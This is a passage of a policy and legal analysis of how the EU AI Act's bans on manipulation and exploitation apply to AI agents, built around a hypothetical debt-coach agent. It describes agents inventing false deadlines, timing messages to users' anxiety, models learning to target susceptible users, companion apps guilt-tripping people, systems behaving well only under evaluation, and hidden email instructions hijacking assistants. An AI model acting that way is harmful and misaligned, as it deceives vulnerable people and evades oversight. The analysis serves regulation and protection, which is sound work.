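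| Possibly relevant to the bans in Article 5 | About 20% | 760 |
| Areas of high-risk use under Annex III | About 10% | 380 |

The Commission examined in detail the last two groups, which together make up about 30% of the total. It found that some of the incidents possibly relevant to the bans already fell under Article 5, and that others were too poorly documented to judge. A "considerable number" either had a possible connection to the bans or involved similarly harmful practices that the bans did not clearly cover. From these it singled out scams and sexual deepfakes, including images of children.

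The Commission's examples of incidents that Article 5 probably covers are real-time biometric identification and emotion recognition at work, which each have their own ban. It gives no example of an incident that clearly met all the conditions of the manipulation or exploitation ban, and no count of such incidents. The exercise is therefore better evidence about the list of bans as a whole than about the two that the Service Desk considers most relevant to agents.

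The data have other weaknesses, several of which the Commission acknowledges. Many incidents happened outside Europe, the summaries are brief, and the database is incomplete and not fully verified. News reports are also a poor way to find manipulation, because people who do not realise that a system has steered them will not report it.

For agents, the main limitation is that the incidents come from a seventeen-month period ending in May 2025, before agents came into wide use. The bans did not yet apply during the first thirteen months. An analysis of these incidents was therefore very unlikely to find gaps that agents had not yet exposed. The Commission also had no decisions or fines under the Act to examine, because enforcement had not begun when the review appeared.

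### Chatbots, dark patterns and scams

The review shows how the European Commission reasons about particular products, and the same reasoning would apply equally to agents. The Commission first considers a practice under the bans, then under the rest of the Act, and then under other EU laws. If these together seem to cover the worst cases, it recommends monitoring.

Companion chatbots and mental health chatbots came up repeatedly in the consultation. The bans may cover the most harmful ones, and the Commission also points to several other rules. All these chatbots must disclose that they are AI, and those that recognise users' emotions may count as high-risk. Data protection law and the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, may add safeguards. If a provider sells a chatbot as a treatment for a specific mental health condition, the chatbot is probably a medical device, which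 must meet stricter requirements. But the Commission admits that most other self-help chatbots fit none of the current high-risk uses.

Smith (2026), in *The Commission reviewed its AI list*, considers this the most revealing part of the review. He writes that therapy chatbots have caused documented deaths in Europe but still fall entirely outside the high-risk rules. "Entirely" is slightly overstated, given the exception for emotion recognition. But his objection shows how heavily the Commission's position relies on the bans. For an ordinary self-help chatbot, the Act offers little between a duty to disclose that it is AI and an outright ban, which applies only if all its conditions are met.

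The Commission relies on consumer law and the Digital Services Act to deal with all but the worst dark patterns and addictive designs. Those laws apply whether or not a company uses AI. This approach is reasonable for many agents too, because a shop whose agent hides the cancel button breaks the same rules as a shop whose website does.

Its conclusion on scams is more tentative. The bans may apply to AI systems intended for fraud, such as one that imitates a family member, if there is a plausible causal link between the system and a significant financial loss. The Commission wants to see how Member States interpret "significant financial harm" before it decides whether the bans cover enough of these cases. It similarly suggests that the bans may cover some AI used in political disinformation, if all the conditions are met.

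These verdicts support the claim that the bans can cover very different products without naming them. But the verdicts are conditional. A ban applies to any product that meets its conditions, and national authorities had yet to rule on the uncertain ones, especially significant harm. The Commission wrote that a more substantive evaluation would be possible only after the bans had applied for at least a year. They had applied for more than fifteen months when it published that statement, but the Commission's evidence was a year old.

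The review identified one potential gap that called for more than monitoring, concerning AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images without consent. Lawmakers closed it within weeks through the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Supporters of the existing framework can fairly cite this as evidence that the EU can add a ban when it finds a clear need. But the speed was partly luck, because Parliament and the Council were already negotiating amendments to the Act, and some lawmakers and governments were pressing for this ban before the review came out.

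The next assessment was due in 2026. The Commission does not appear to have published it by early December, but there were signs of preparation. According to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, Member States shared their experience with the prohibited practices at an AI Board meeting on 18 November. Two days earlier, the Act's Advisory Forum, which brings together companies and civil society, discussed AI agents and AI companions as possible topics for its future advice. This second assessment could draw on evidence from the period when agents spread, but on only a few months of enforcement.

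### Enough powers, too few resources

Some politicians who criticise the Commission still agree with it about the law. Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament and a lead negotiator of the Act, told Soares that the AI Office can obtain access to models, evaluate them independently, require companies to reduce risks and "ultimately restrict or recall dangerous models placed on the EU market". He thinks the office lacks political backing, resources and technical expertise. If he is right, a new law on agents would not help much, because the same understaffed office would have to enforce it.

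Civil society groups made a similar case in an open letter to EU leaders in November 2026, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, joined by two members of Parliament and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, asked the Commission to follow up its requests for information with the stronger measures it already has, including evaluations, fines and removal from the market. They also pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and asked the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations. The newsletter also reports that Axel Voss, a German member of Parliament, complained that enforcement was "not on the level" he would like.

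The powers that Benifei lists concern models. They would help against a model that tends to deceive people, whichever agent a company builds on it. But the bans on manipulation and exploitation apply to AI systems, and national market surveillance authorities enforce most of those rules, so a well-funded AI Office would not by itself bring a case against the debt coach.

Benifei also considers the existing law incomplete. He told Soares that Europe needs clearer rules "to disincentivize corporate irresponsibility", and in October, after the EU had withdrawn its proposed AI Liability Directive, he argued to Jahangir for new liability legislation. Voss has also complained that the EU has neglected liability. Both want regulators to use their existing powers, but fines go to public funds, so someone in Marta's position would still need a legal route to recover her €6,626.

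## The case that agents need guidance, standards or new law

The powers that Benifei lists help only if companies and regulators know what the Act requires of an agent, and critics doubt that they do. Critics make two complaints. The practical one is that the Act applies to agents but providers lack the guidance and technical standards they need to comply. The structural one is that the Act rests on assumptions about AI systems that don't hold for agents. More guidance and standards could settle the practical complaint but would only partly answer the structural one.

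### Missing guidance and standards

The Act leaves much of its detail to technical standards. For example, it requires a high-risk system to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy without saying what that level is. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing documents that turn such phrases into requirements an engineer can test. Once the EU's Official Journal cites a standard, a provider that follows it gets a "presumption of conformity", meaning authorities presume that it meets the matching legal requirement. Until then, providers must work from the text of the Act.

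Nannini and colleagues reviewed the seven main draft standards as they stood in January 2026. They expect the drafts to help with some problems, such as restricting what an agent can access, but they identify three risks that the drafts leave out:

- agents that delegate work to other agents
- memory that builds up between sessions and changes how an agent behaves
- agents that find and connect to tools the provider never assessed

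The debt coach illustrates the risk from memory. A provider that tested the coach before release, with an empty memory, would not have seen it move its messages to the hour when Marta worried most. Outsiders cannot easily check the list, because confidentiality rules covered six of the seven drafts and Nannini and colleagues therefore describe those only in general terms.

By early 2026 the AI Office had published nothing on agents beyond the Service Desk's preliminary answer. Under Article 96, the Commission must issue guidelines on "substantial modification", a change after release large enough to require a new assessment, but the article sets no deadline. The Commission also missed its 2 February 2026 deadline for guidelines on which systems are high-risk.

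The Future Society, an AI governance non-profit, had reached a similar view in June 2025. Its report *Ahead of the Curve*, by Amin Oueslati and Robin Staes-Polet, examined which measures each company involved in an agent should take. Nannini and colleagues quote its conclusion that the standards under development "will likely fail to fully address risks from agents". In a talk about the report, *Governing AI Agents Under the EU AI Act*, Staes-Polet stressed that the Act has separate requirements for models and systems.

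The law firm Bristows' *Spotlight on agentic AI* says that agents are more likely than earlier kinds of AI to trigger the Act's main requirements, and that compliance gets harder once a system acts instead of merely responding. It can also be unclear which risk category a system belongs in. Gardhouse and colleagues cite a study in which experts could not conclusively assign nearly 40% of 106 uses of AI to a risk category. The study dates from March 2023, before the Act's wording was final, but Gardhouse and colleagues add two current examples. An agent that trains employees on the job may or may not count as vocational training, and one that analyses leases may, during a lawsuit, come close to evaluating evidence for a court.

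Finished standards would still leave some of this uncertainty. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, the standard on accuracy offers metrics and methods but no threshold at which a system is accurate enough to sell. Providers would still decide that themselves and defend the decision later.

### What has appeared since

Some of the gaps have narrowed. On 19 May 2026 the Commission published draft guidelines on high-risk classification. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, the guidelines treat a general-purpose AI system as high-risk unless its provider excludes high-risk uses throughout its instructions, contracts and terms of service. A disclaimer is not enough if the same materials show that those uses are feasible and foreseeable. A company selling an office agent that can rank job applicants would therefore have to exclude recruitment consistently in these documents, or meet the high-risk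 requirements once they apply. This is a draft answer to one of the main questions Nannini and colleagues raised, which was how to classify a platform whose provider cannot predict how customers will use it.

Hogan Lovells' *The Month in 5 Bytes* (2026) reports that draft guidelines on the transparency duties appeared on 8 May. The standards were taking longer, and in mid-2026 Gardhouse and colleagues expected them in the last quarter of the year. Nannini and colleagues had warned that from mid-2026 to late 2027 companies would face enforceable requirements without finished standards, under both the AI Act and the EU's law on product cybersecurity. The Digital Omnibus has since removed much of that problem under the AI Act by postponing the high-risk rules.

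The most concrete official guidance on agents that Nannini and colleagues describe comes from Spain's data protection authority, which published 71 pages on agents in February 2026. Under its "rule of 2", adapted from security engineering, an agent without human oversight should combine at most two of these three things: processing input from untrusted sources, accessing sensitive data, and taking autonomous action that affects people. An assistant that reads incoming email and can open bank statements should therefore ask its user before it makes a payment. Otherwise a stranger could hide instructions in an email and have the assistant carry them out. The authority wrote this rule under existing data protection law, which supports the view that guidance can achieve a good deal without new law.

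### Assumptions that agents strain

Gardhouse and colleagues think the problem starts earlier, with the Act's description of AI systems. In their reading, that description rests on the tacit assumptions that a system's boundary can be drawn at release, that its risks then stay fairly stable, and that responsibility divides along clear roles.

Anthropic's vending machine casts doubt on the first two assumptions. The same system did much better in Anthropic's offices than at the Wall Street Journal, where it dealt with different people. Its risks depended on who talked to it, which suppliers it could reach and how much money it could spend, none of which a provider determines when it releases a product. The agent also behaved in ways that a test of single answers would probably have missed. During the first trial, it offered to deliver goods in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When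 told that it was a computer program, it tried to contact Anthropic's security team.

The assumption about roles fails when one company trains the model, another builds the agent, a third runs it and others supply its tools. The Act largely leaves out tool suppliers, although an agent can do little without their tools.

The existing framework partly addresses these problems. The Act obliges providers of high-risk systems to manage risks throughout a system's life, and the code of practice for the most capable models calls for testing the models with tools. Gardhouse and colleagues acknowledge both. Their vending machine example is also of limited relevance to the ban on manipulation, because for the most part employees manipulated the agent into giving discounts, which is the reverse of what Article 5(1)(a) prohibits.

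### What the critics ask for

Despite its title, *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents* (Gardhouse and Oueslati, 2026) does not call for new legislation. Gardhouse and Oueslati want the standards to explain how human oversight can work for autonomous agents, how to manage data that an agent collects continuously, and what accuracy means in tasks with no single right answer, such as allocating housing assistance. They also want the AI Office to give providers of models with systemic risk guidance on which uses of their models in agents they must foresee, what counts as adequate protection against loss of control, and who must deal with risks that arise only when agents interact.

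This repeats the practical complaint, and the two people making it also make the structural one. Oueslati co-wrote The Future Society's report, this article and the longer study with Gardhouse and Noam Kolt, so the three works do not independently confirm one another.

The longer study goes further, recommending that regulators look at an agent's surroundings, including its tools and permissions, and make more use of contract law, tort law and financial regulation. It also recommends that the AI Office or another central body pool the information companies already report, and that regulators get continuing insight into how agents behave instead of one-off reports. The study also considers recent laws in California and New York that place duties on large developers instead of tying them to particular models. These laws avoid some of the EU's classification problems, but they may miss a highly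 capable agent from a small company.

Gardhouse and colleagues conclude that the main problem is "regulatory fit" rather than scope. They say lawmakers should look beyond refining current legislation and expand regulators' expertise and capacity. Theirs is the most developed version of the structural criticism, and it does not call for a separate law on AI agents.

### The argument against a fixed intended purpose

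Osmond and Jego (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, call the Act's reliance on a static "intended purpose" a foundational flaw. An agent chooses new steps as it goes, so in their view the developer cannot foresee any of its intermediate actions. They also think the division between provider and deployer breaks down in practice. For example, a company that takes a freely available model, adds software that lets it act repeatedly and connects it to a live database has changed what the system can do, even though it only set out to use someone else's model.

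The argument about purpose conflates an agent's purpose with its individual steps. A provider cannot list every web page that a recruitment agent will open, but it knows that the agent will assess applicants, and the Act's high-risk classification depends on that purpose. Some kinds of step are also foreseeable. A firm that rewards a sales agent for closing deals can expect it to try false deadlines, even if nobody can predict the exact wording or timing. Osmond and Jego's argument is stronger for general-purpose agents, which have no particular purpose. The draft guidelines of May 2026 address that case by taking into account all of a provider's materials, not only its disclaimer.

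Taken literally, their claim would also help the companies they want to regulate. Under the Commission's guidelines on prohibited practices, whether the ban applies depends partly on whether the provider could reasonably have foreseen the harm. If the law accepted that all of an agent's intermediate actions are unforeseeable, every provider could readily defend itself by saying it couldn't have foreseen the harm.

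### How much of this concerns the bans

Very little of the criticism is about manipulation or exploitation. In their account of how the Act classifies agents, Nannini and colleagues spend one sentence on the two bans, repeating the Commission's remark that they are particularly relevant. Osmond and Jego object to the Act's definitions and roles. Gardhouse and Oueslati do not mention Article 5. The longer study with Kolt mentions the two bans once, in a passage on the misuse of agents. It objects that they "target narrowly defined forms of misuse" and do not require deployers to anticipate new ones, such as an attacker taking over someone else's agent.

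The complaint about standards does not apply to the bans, because CEN and CENELEC are writing the standards for the high-risk requirements. A company does not need a standard to know that its agent must not make up a wage seizure. The Commission explained the Article 5 bans in its guidelines of February 2025.

Two of the three strained assumptions also matter less here. The bans apply for as long as anyone uses a system, so they cover an agent that only becomes manipulative in its fifth week. They also do not depend on the provider's declared purpose. The assumption that roles are clear still matters, because the bans bind providers and deployers within their respective responsibilities, and somebody has to establish what those are.

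The longer study gives an example close to what the bans cover, in which an attacker takes over an agent that gives advice on money or health. Each answer still looks helpful, but over time the agent steers the user by stressing certain facts, framing the options and exploiting moments of vulnerability. Gardhouse and colleagues use the case to show that safeguards which check one exchange at a time will probably miss the harm. The slow pace is no defence under Article 5(1)(a), since recital 29 includes harms that accumulate. But the manipulation would be hard to prove, because an authority would need the whole series of conversations to see the pattern.

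### Whether a law on agents would come too early

Opponents of an early amendment can reply, with good evidence, that it would fix in law a concept that is still changing. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within AI Act* says that people use "AI agent" colloquially for different kinds of artefacts, and that the term's relation to "agentic AI" is still evolving. Osmond and Jego compared eleven regulatory and policy frameworks and found technical faults in their definitions. For instance, the European Data Protection Supervisor reserves "agentic AI" for a system that coordinates several agents, which would leave out a single agent with access to a bank account.

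Standards bodies have run into the same problem. A working group at ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body, left browsers with AI agent functions out of its browser cybersecurity standard because, according to Nannini and colleagues, the technology was too new and changing too fast to standardise. The objection therefore applies to detailed standards as well as new law, and it favours guidance, which the Commission can revise most easily.

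Osmond and Jego propose a definition, based on the documentation of six AI developers, that describes an agent as "operating within prescribed instructions and guardrails". Read strictly, a statute with that wording would not cover an agent that had no guardrails or had broken through them, which is the kind legislators would most want to cover.

The reply is weaker against rules that do not depend on the word "agent". Spain's rule of 2 refers to what a system can access and do, so it will still make sense if the vocabulary changes. An amendment to Article 5 would not need to define "agent" either. For example, if the word "purposefully" turned out to exclude manipulation that nobody planned, lawmakers could change it for all AI systems.

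Waiting also has a drawback. Nannini and colleagues warn that the first standards will set interpretations that will be hard to reverse in later revisions. But the Digital Omnibus took only about seven months from proposal to adoption. If the EU can amend the Act that quickly, it can wait for better evidence, and it can also repair a mistake if it acts too soon.

### Proposals for rules specific to agents

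Lawmakers could have added rules on agents through the Digital Omnibus, but did not. Hogan Lovells notes that the amendment left the Act's risk-based structure intact, and expects further adjustments as companies run into practical problems.

Proposals from outside the EU institutions vary in ambition. In October 2025, the European policy committee of the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society for computer scientists, published a brief on systemic risks from agents that questioned whether existing oversight mechanisms are adequate. The society's announcement, *Influential Policy Group Proposes Fundamental Rethinking of AI Regulation in Europe*, presents the brief as a call to start afresh. In *Operationalizing the EU AI Act for Multi-Agent AI Systems*, a policy brief from the Canadian research institute Mila, Nugteren has the narrower aim of finding ways to apply the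 existing Act to interacting agents from different providers, and mostly leaves aside products in which one provider controls all the agents. Both briefs are recommendations without legal force.

A July 2025 study commissioned by the European Parliament recommends a regulation making companies strictly liable for high-risk AI, so that victims would not have to prove fault. Benifei has also called for new liability legislation. Such a law could help people harmed by some agents, but it would not be specific to agents, and the study is advice to legislators, not a bill.

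Other countries have moved sooner, mostly with non-binding measures. Nannini and colleagues credit Singapore with the first national governance framework specifically for agents. Under the framework, organisations should limit an agent's risks in advance and keep people meaningfully accountable. The US standards agency NIST began an initiative on agent standards in February 2026, and a group of British regulators has asked for views on agents. Hogan Lovells also reports on Chinese rules for "intelligent agents". None of these measures changes what a company must do under the EU's bans.

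### Where the two sides disagree

Supporters of the existing rules and their critics agree that the Act covers most agents and that regulators need more expertise. They part on six questions:

- Do the bans apply when an agent starts to manipulate people although nobody designed or told it to?
- If an agent causes harm directly through its tools, without manipulating anyone, is that a gap in the bans or a matter for other laws?
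- When several companies build, equip and run one agent, can the roles of provider and deployer show which of them must answer for a breach?
- Does the Act protect outsiders from an agent that its developer is still testing or uses only internally?
- Do the rules on high-risk systems, transparency and models make up for what the bans leave out, given that agents can change after release?
- Can the responsible authorities find out what an agent told its users, and do they have the staff and powers to act on it?

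## Whether the bans reach manipulation that nobody designed

In the earlier example, the firm behind the debt coach had set its agent to seek out people who had missed payments, so the firm's intentions were fairly plain. Suppose instead that the firm tells the agent only to arrange as many loans as possible, and keeps training it on the results of past conversations. Customers who think an offer is about to expire sign sooner, so the agent begins to invent deadlines. Marta takes the same loan and loses €6,626, as before. Nobody at the firm told the agent to invent deadlines, and perhaps nobody there has read the messages.

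Any agent that a company trains or instructs to raise sales or keep people talking may arrive at manipulative tactics because they work. Whether the manipulation ban covers these tactics depends largely on the word "purposefully" in Article 5(1)(a), which prohibits "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" without specifying whose purpose counts.

### Where intention could matter

A company could say that it did not mean to use the technique, that it did not mean to distort anyone's behaviour, or that it did not mean to hurt anyone.

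| Element | Wording of Article 5(1)(a) | Must a person intend it? |
|---|---|---|
| Technique | "purposefully manipulative or deceptive" | Disputed |
| Distorted behaviour | "the objective, or the effect" | No, the effect is enough |
| Significant harm | "causes or is reasonably likely to cause" | No |

*Recital 29* states that neither the provider nor the deployer needs to have intended the harm. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the original proposal covered only systems intended to change behaviour, but during the negotiations lawmakers added systems that merely have that effect. The firm therefore gains nothing by showing that it never wanted to mislead Marta or cost her money. It can still argue that its agent used no "purposefully manipulative" technique, because no person had that purpose.

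### The argument for a human purpose

In ordinary speech, purposes belong to people, not software. Lawmakers wrote "purposefully manipulative" rather than just "manipulative", and an interpretation that gives the adverb no meaning is hard to defend. The drafting history offers some support, because the negotiations that added the "effect" alternative also extended the ban, which had covered only subliminal techniques, to manipulative ones. On this view, lawmakers stopped requiring intent to change behaviour but still required the technique to be purposeful.

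Recital 29 also mentions circumstances in which it may not be possible to assume "an intention to distort behaviour". That passage would be odd if intention were irrelevant under the Act. The Commission favours a narrow interpretation of Article 5, and a company can fairly ask for a clear warning before it pays a fine for software behaviour that nobody designed.

Another argument comes from the 2026 amendment's new bans on sexual imagery. According to Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*, a law firm's summary, these bans apply if generating such material is the system's intended purpose, or if it is a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome and the provider has not taken reasonable and adequate safety measures. Lawmakers evidently know how to cover unintended behaviour explicitly, but Article 5(1)(a) contains no such wording.

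### The argument that the system's own aim is enough

The European Commission takes the opposite view in its guidelines on prohibited practices. It notes in paragraph 69 that the ban refers to the AI system itself as what "deploys" the technique, and concludes that a system can be the manipulator even if neither the provider nor the deployer designed or used it that way. It says a system may learn manipulation from training data that contain many examples of it, or from training on human feedback if manipulating people earns good ratings. In paragraph 73, the Commission says much the same about deception, which a system may learn simply because it improves performance on the assigned task. The debt coach's deadlines fit that description closely.

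This reading also fits the Act's definition of an AI system, which allows for implicit objectives, meaning ones that nobody programmed. A system with such objectives can also have techniques that serve them.

This side can also cite Recital 29, which describes the prohibited techniques as "other manipulative or deceptive techniques", without "purposefully". The European Commission's May 2026 review leaves the word out too, when it considers companion chatbots that exert "subliminal, manipulative, or deceptive influence". A recital cannot override an article, and the Commission's phrasing proves little, but the recital suggests that lawmakers did not regard "purposefully" as a separate requirement.

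The dispute over "purposefully" may not matter when an agent lies. The Commission lists deceptive techniques separately from purposefully manipulative ones, which implies that "purposefully" qualifies only "manipulative". An invented deadline would then count as deceptive whether or not anyone acted on purpose. "Purposefully" would still matter for tactics that involve no falsehood, such as writing to Marta late in the evening when she is most worried. A company could reply that the word naturally applies to both adjectives, and the English sentence allows that reading.

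The practical argument against requiring a human purpose is that it would reward ignorance. A firm that wrote the false deadline into a script for its AI system would break the law, while a competitor that let its agent discover the same sentence would not, even though their customers would receive identical messages.

Under the Commission's definition in paragraph 67, a technique counts as "purposefully" manipulative if it "objectively" aims to manipulate, even if nobody designed it to. Paragraph 69 exempts manipulation that is "merely incidental", provided that the provider has taken appropriate precautions where significant harm is reasonably likely. The Commission does not define "incidental". A sensible test would treat behaviour as more than incidental if it helps the system reach its goal and recurs in similar situations. Under that test, a deadline that the coach invents for one hesitant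 customer after another, and that raises the number of loans, would not be incidental, whereas a wrong date in a single message that makes nobody more likely to sign would be.

On balance, the Commission has the better argument. The new bans on sexual imagery are weak evidence of what lawmakers meant in 2024. They also concern what a system produces, so lawmakers did not need to use the "effect" wording that already covers unintended results in Article 5(1)(a). But a defendant could still plausibly rely on the word "purposefully" in that article, and the Commission's guidelines do not bind the Court of Justice.

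The sales agent is also an easier case than it first appears, because the firm wanted people to take out loans and left the means to the agent. A court that required a human purpose might still find one if the firm saw the false deadlines working and left them in place. A harder case is a general assistant that was trained by its provider to earn users' approval and flatters a patient into stopping their medication. Nobody wanted to influence the patient in any direction, so the ban would cover the assistant only under the Commission's reading.

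### Whether learned behaviour can be an external factor

A company that loses the argument about purpose may turn to recital 29's passage on distortion caused by factors that are external to the AI system, outside the provider's or deployer's control, and perhaps not reasonably foreseeable. A tactic that the agent learned in training is not external to the system, because training made the system behave as it does. Trouble in a user's private life, the Commission's example, is much more clearly external.

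Agents complicate this because they take in outside material while they work. The debt coach learned from Marta's replies that she worries at night. That information came from outside the system, but the system used it to schedule sales messages. An agent might also search the web for ways to improve its offers, find an aggressive sales manual and copy its tactics. The manual is external, but the firm chose to give its agent web access and could foresee that the agent would find bad advice there.

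The claim is more plausible if an attacker hides instructions in a document and the agent then lies to its user, because those instructions come from outside. But the firm would still struggle to argue that it could not have foreseen the attack, since this kind of attack is well known and Spain's "rule of 2" is meant to guard against it. A firm that built its agent on another company's model may argue that the tactic came from the model, whose training it did not control. That may affect which company is responsible for the breach, but the tactic is still not external to the system, because the model is part of it.

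A genuinely external factor also helps a company less under the recital than under the guidelines. Under the recital, it means only that it may not be possible to assume an intention to distort behaviour. The ban also covers systems that have this effect without any intention, and the recital leaves that part of the ban unchanged. In paragraph 96 of the guidelines, the Commission goes further and disregards such factors when considering what caused the harm.

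Companies will probably find it harder to argue that they could not have foreseen an AI system learning to manipulate people. Since February 2025, the guidelines have described both ways this can happen, and they cite research on each. For example, a company that trains a sales agent on the agent's own success rate can hardly claim that the resulting manipulation was unforeseeable.

### The exploitation ban lacks the word

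Article 5(1)(b) applies only if a system "exploits" one of the listed vulnerabilities, and it does not contain the word "purposefully". If the coach learns that people in arrears give in sooner and puts more pressure on them, an authority can avoid the dispute about purpose by relying on this ban.

The ban would still require proof of exploitation. That word can suggest awareness, but the Commission's definition does not require a human plan. The Commission's examples are less consistent. It says that unintended bias against poor people is not automatically exploitation. But in paragraph 112, it finds exploitation where a chatbot built for personalised conversation detects discontent among users who happen to be migrants and uses it to push them towards extremist views. Nothing in that example suggests that the provider planned this.

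The two examples are compatible if the deciding factor is whether the system uses a person's vulnerability to influence them. A loan model that rejects too many poor applicants because of flawed data does not do this, but a coach that detects financial desperation and adjusts its pressure accordingly does, even if no employee knows about it.

The exploitation ban does not apply when the vulnerability is not on its list. Loneliness is the obvious example, because the Commission excludes it and companion chatbots attract lonely people. If an agent learned to keep such users online by making them feel guilty, only the manipulation ban could apply, and the meaning of "purposefully" would matter again.

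### Texas and the alternative of intent

Texas's manipulation ban, by contrast, requires intent. The state's Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, passed as House Bill 149 and in force since January 2026, prohibits developing or deploying an AI system in a way that intentionally aims to incite or encourage people to harm themselves, harm others or commit crimes.

A chatbot might drift into encouraging self-harm after weeks of conversation, although its provider wanted only to keep users engaged. In Texas, the state would have to show that the provider intended that result, which would be very difficult. In the EU, under the Commission's interpretation, an authority could act on the basis of the chatbot's effect and the provider's failure to prevent it. The Texas ban would not cover the debt coach even if the firm had planned every lie, because financial loss is not among the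 outcomes the ban lists.

The Texas rule is narrower than the EU's, but it requires less proof in some respects. If the intention is clear, the state does not have to show that anyone followed the encouragement or suffered significant harm. The rule also gives companies more certainty, because a developer knows what it set out to do. For agents, that certainty comes with weaker protection for the public, because the developer's intentions may be a poor guide to how the agent behaves.

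### What experiments show about learned manipulation

Models can learn to manipulate without being instructed to. In the clearest early demonstration, from 2024, Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained language models to win approval from simulated users (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, 2025). They used reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward, and the models learned to manipulate and deceive users to get approval. Even when only 2% of the simulated users were susceptible, the models learned to recognise and target them while treating everyone else properly.

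This experiment reproduces in a laboratory the feedback problem from paragraph 69 of the guidelines. It supports the claim that a system can acquire a manipulative technique that nobody wrote into it. It also shows why authorities may need to look beyond the "average" person, because an average user of such a system would notice nothing wrong. But the users were simulated, so the experiment cannot show that a real person's decision changed or that anyone suffered harm. The exploitation ban would also require the users' susceptibility to correspond to age, disability or poverty, and in a simulation it does not.

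Google DeepMind tested something closer to the sales agent. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine studies of Google's Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 participants in the UK, the US and India. Participants gave their view of a public policy, divided an imaginary sum between two investment funds, or chose between two food supplements. About a third then read one-sided information cards. The others chatted with the model for at least five exchanges while it pursued a hidden goal, such as steering them towards the riskier fund. In half of these chats, the researchers had told the model to use manipulative tactics. In the other half, they gave it only the goal and an instruction not to invent misinformation or deceive the participant.

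In the conversations about public policy, the researchers counted eight kinds of manipulative cues, including appeals to fear or guilt, false promises and false urgency. The model used at least one of them in 30.3% of its replies when told to manipulate, and in 8.8% even when given only a goal. If the 8.8% rate held for the debt coach, about three of its 38 messages to Marta would contain such a cue.

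The 8.8% figure is the best evidence here that a goal alone can produce manipulative behaviour in a recent commercial model. But those replies may not all have contained prohibited techniques. A warning that a policy will close hospitals, for example, appeals to fear but may be an honest argument. The researchers used a second language model to count the replies and had checked its accuracy only for conversations about public policy, so there are no comparable figures for finance or health.

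Akbulut and colleagues also measured what people did afterwards. Chatting with the model, rather than reading the cards, made participants more likely to sign a petition and, in the finance studies, to stake a small bonus on their chosen investment strategy. This is relevant to the requirement that people take a decision they "would not have otherwise taken". Unlike an experimenter, an authority with a single complaint has no comparison group, so it has to guess what the person would have done without the agent.

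However, the comparison was between a conversation and a set of cards, so the difference includes the effect of any honest persuasion. Instructions to manipulate more than tripled the rate of cues but made no significant difference to what people believed or did on most measures. The exceptions were that participants in finance were more likely to strengthen their existing view and those in health were more likely to reverse theirs. Participants also tended to change less in conversations that appealed to fear or guilt. The studies are therefore much better evidence that the model influences decisions than that it does so through manipulation, but the ban requires a link between the technique and the decision.

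For ethical reasons, the experiments barely tested for significant harm. The funds and supplements were fictitious, and only a few pounds or dollars were at stake. Akbulut and colleagues explain that they deliberately measured something milder than the harm Article 5 requires. They also did not test highly personalised manipulation of vulnerable people, which is where the bans matter most. None of the three countries is in the EU, and results differed between countries, especially between India and the other two, so an authority could not assume that the findings hold for consumers in Germany or Spain.

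*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), by Julian De Freitas and colleagues, studied how popular companion apps already on sale reply when a user says goodbye. More than a third of the replies used an emotional tactic, such as making the user feel guilty for leaving or hinting at something they would miss. In experiments with American adults, such replies made people engage up to fourteen times as much after their goodbye as they otherwise would have.

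That is evidence of both a technique and an effect on behaviour. Significant harm is harder to show. A few more minutes of chatting does not qualify, and under the Commission's guidelines the ban does not cover companion apps that only increase engagement. An authority would need evidence that repeated tactics of this kind lead to dependence or worse. It also could not tell from the replies whether a developer requested the tactic or the model learned it in training. On the Commission's reading it would not need to know, but if the ban requires a human purpose, it would have to find out from the company's internal records.

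### Safeguards in the design of an agent

Under paragraph 40 of the guidelines, providers must not market a system that is reasonably likely to behave in a prohibited way. The European Commission expects them to build in "effective and verifiable" safeguards against reasonably foreseeable harmful behaviour, as far as is feasible and proportionate. For a general-purpose chatbot, it mentions safe and ethical design, technical safeguards, restrictions on use, user controls and suitable instructions. It does not explain what these mean for an agent that learns from its results, but the experiments suggest some answers.

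The choice of objective comes first. If the debt coach is rewarded when a customer signs, a false deadline can increase its reward. The firm could instead count a loan as a success only if the customer confirms it the next day, after a standard notice has explained the fee and the free advice service. A false deadline would then be much less effective, because the customer would have time to discover the truth. The agent might still learn to prepare customers for the notice, so a better objective reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. User ratings are a poor substitute, given what Williams and colleagues found when they trained models on approval.

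Tests before release should give the agent its real commercial goal, since a model that behaves well when answering neutral questions may behave differently when it is trying to sell something. The tests also need to include users who are susceptible to manipulation. If 2% of users are susceptible, a test with 50 randomly chosen users has a better than one-in-three chance of including none of them, and the firm would need about 150 users for a 95% chance of including at least one. The firm would do better to deliberately recruit people in arrears, with ethical safeguards and no real loans.

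Simulated users are cheaper to test with, but the model in the DeepMind studies used more manipulative cues with them than with real participants. Williams and colleagues found that further safety training and using other models to screen out bad responses helped in some settings but produced subtler manipulation in others. Some systems may also behave well only while someone is testing them. In paragraph 73, the Commission gives an example of deception in which a system detects an evaluation and suspends its bad behaviour until the evaluation ends. The Commission says this may be prohibited if significant harm is reasonably likely.

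A short test cannot reproduce five weeks of messages, so the firm also has to monitor the agent in use. Software can easily compare every deadline the agent mentions with the firm's loan records and block the message if no such deadline exists. Other checks require the whole history of a customer relationship. For example, the firm could check whether the agent writes more often or later at night to people in financial trouble, and whether customers drop other sources of help after talking to it. These records contain sensitive information, and under paragraph 41, providers' attempts to detect misuse must comply with EU law and must not become general monitoring of what deployers do.

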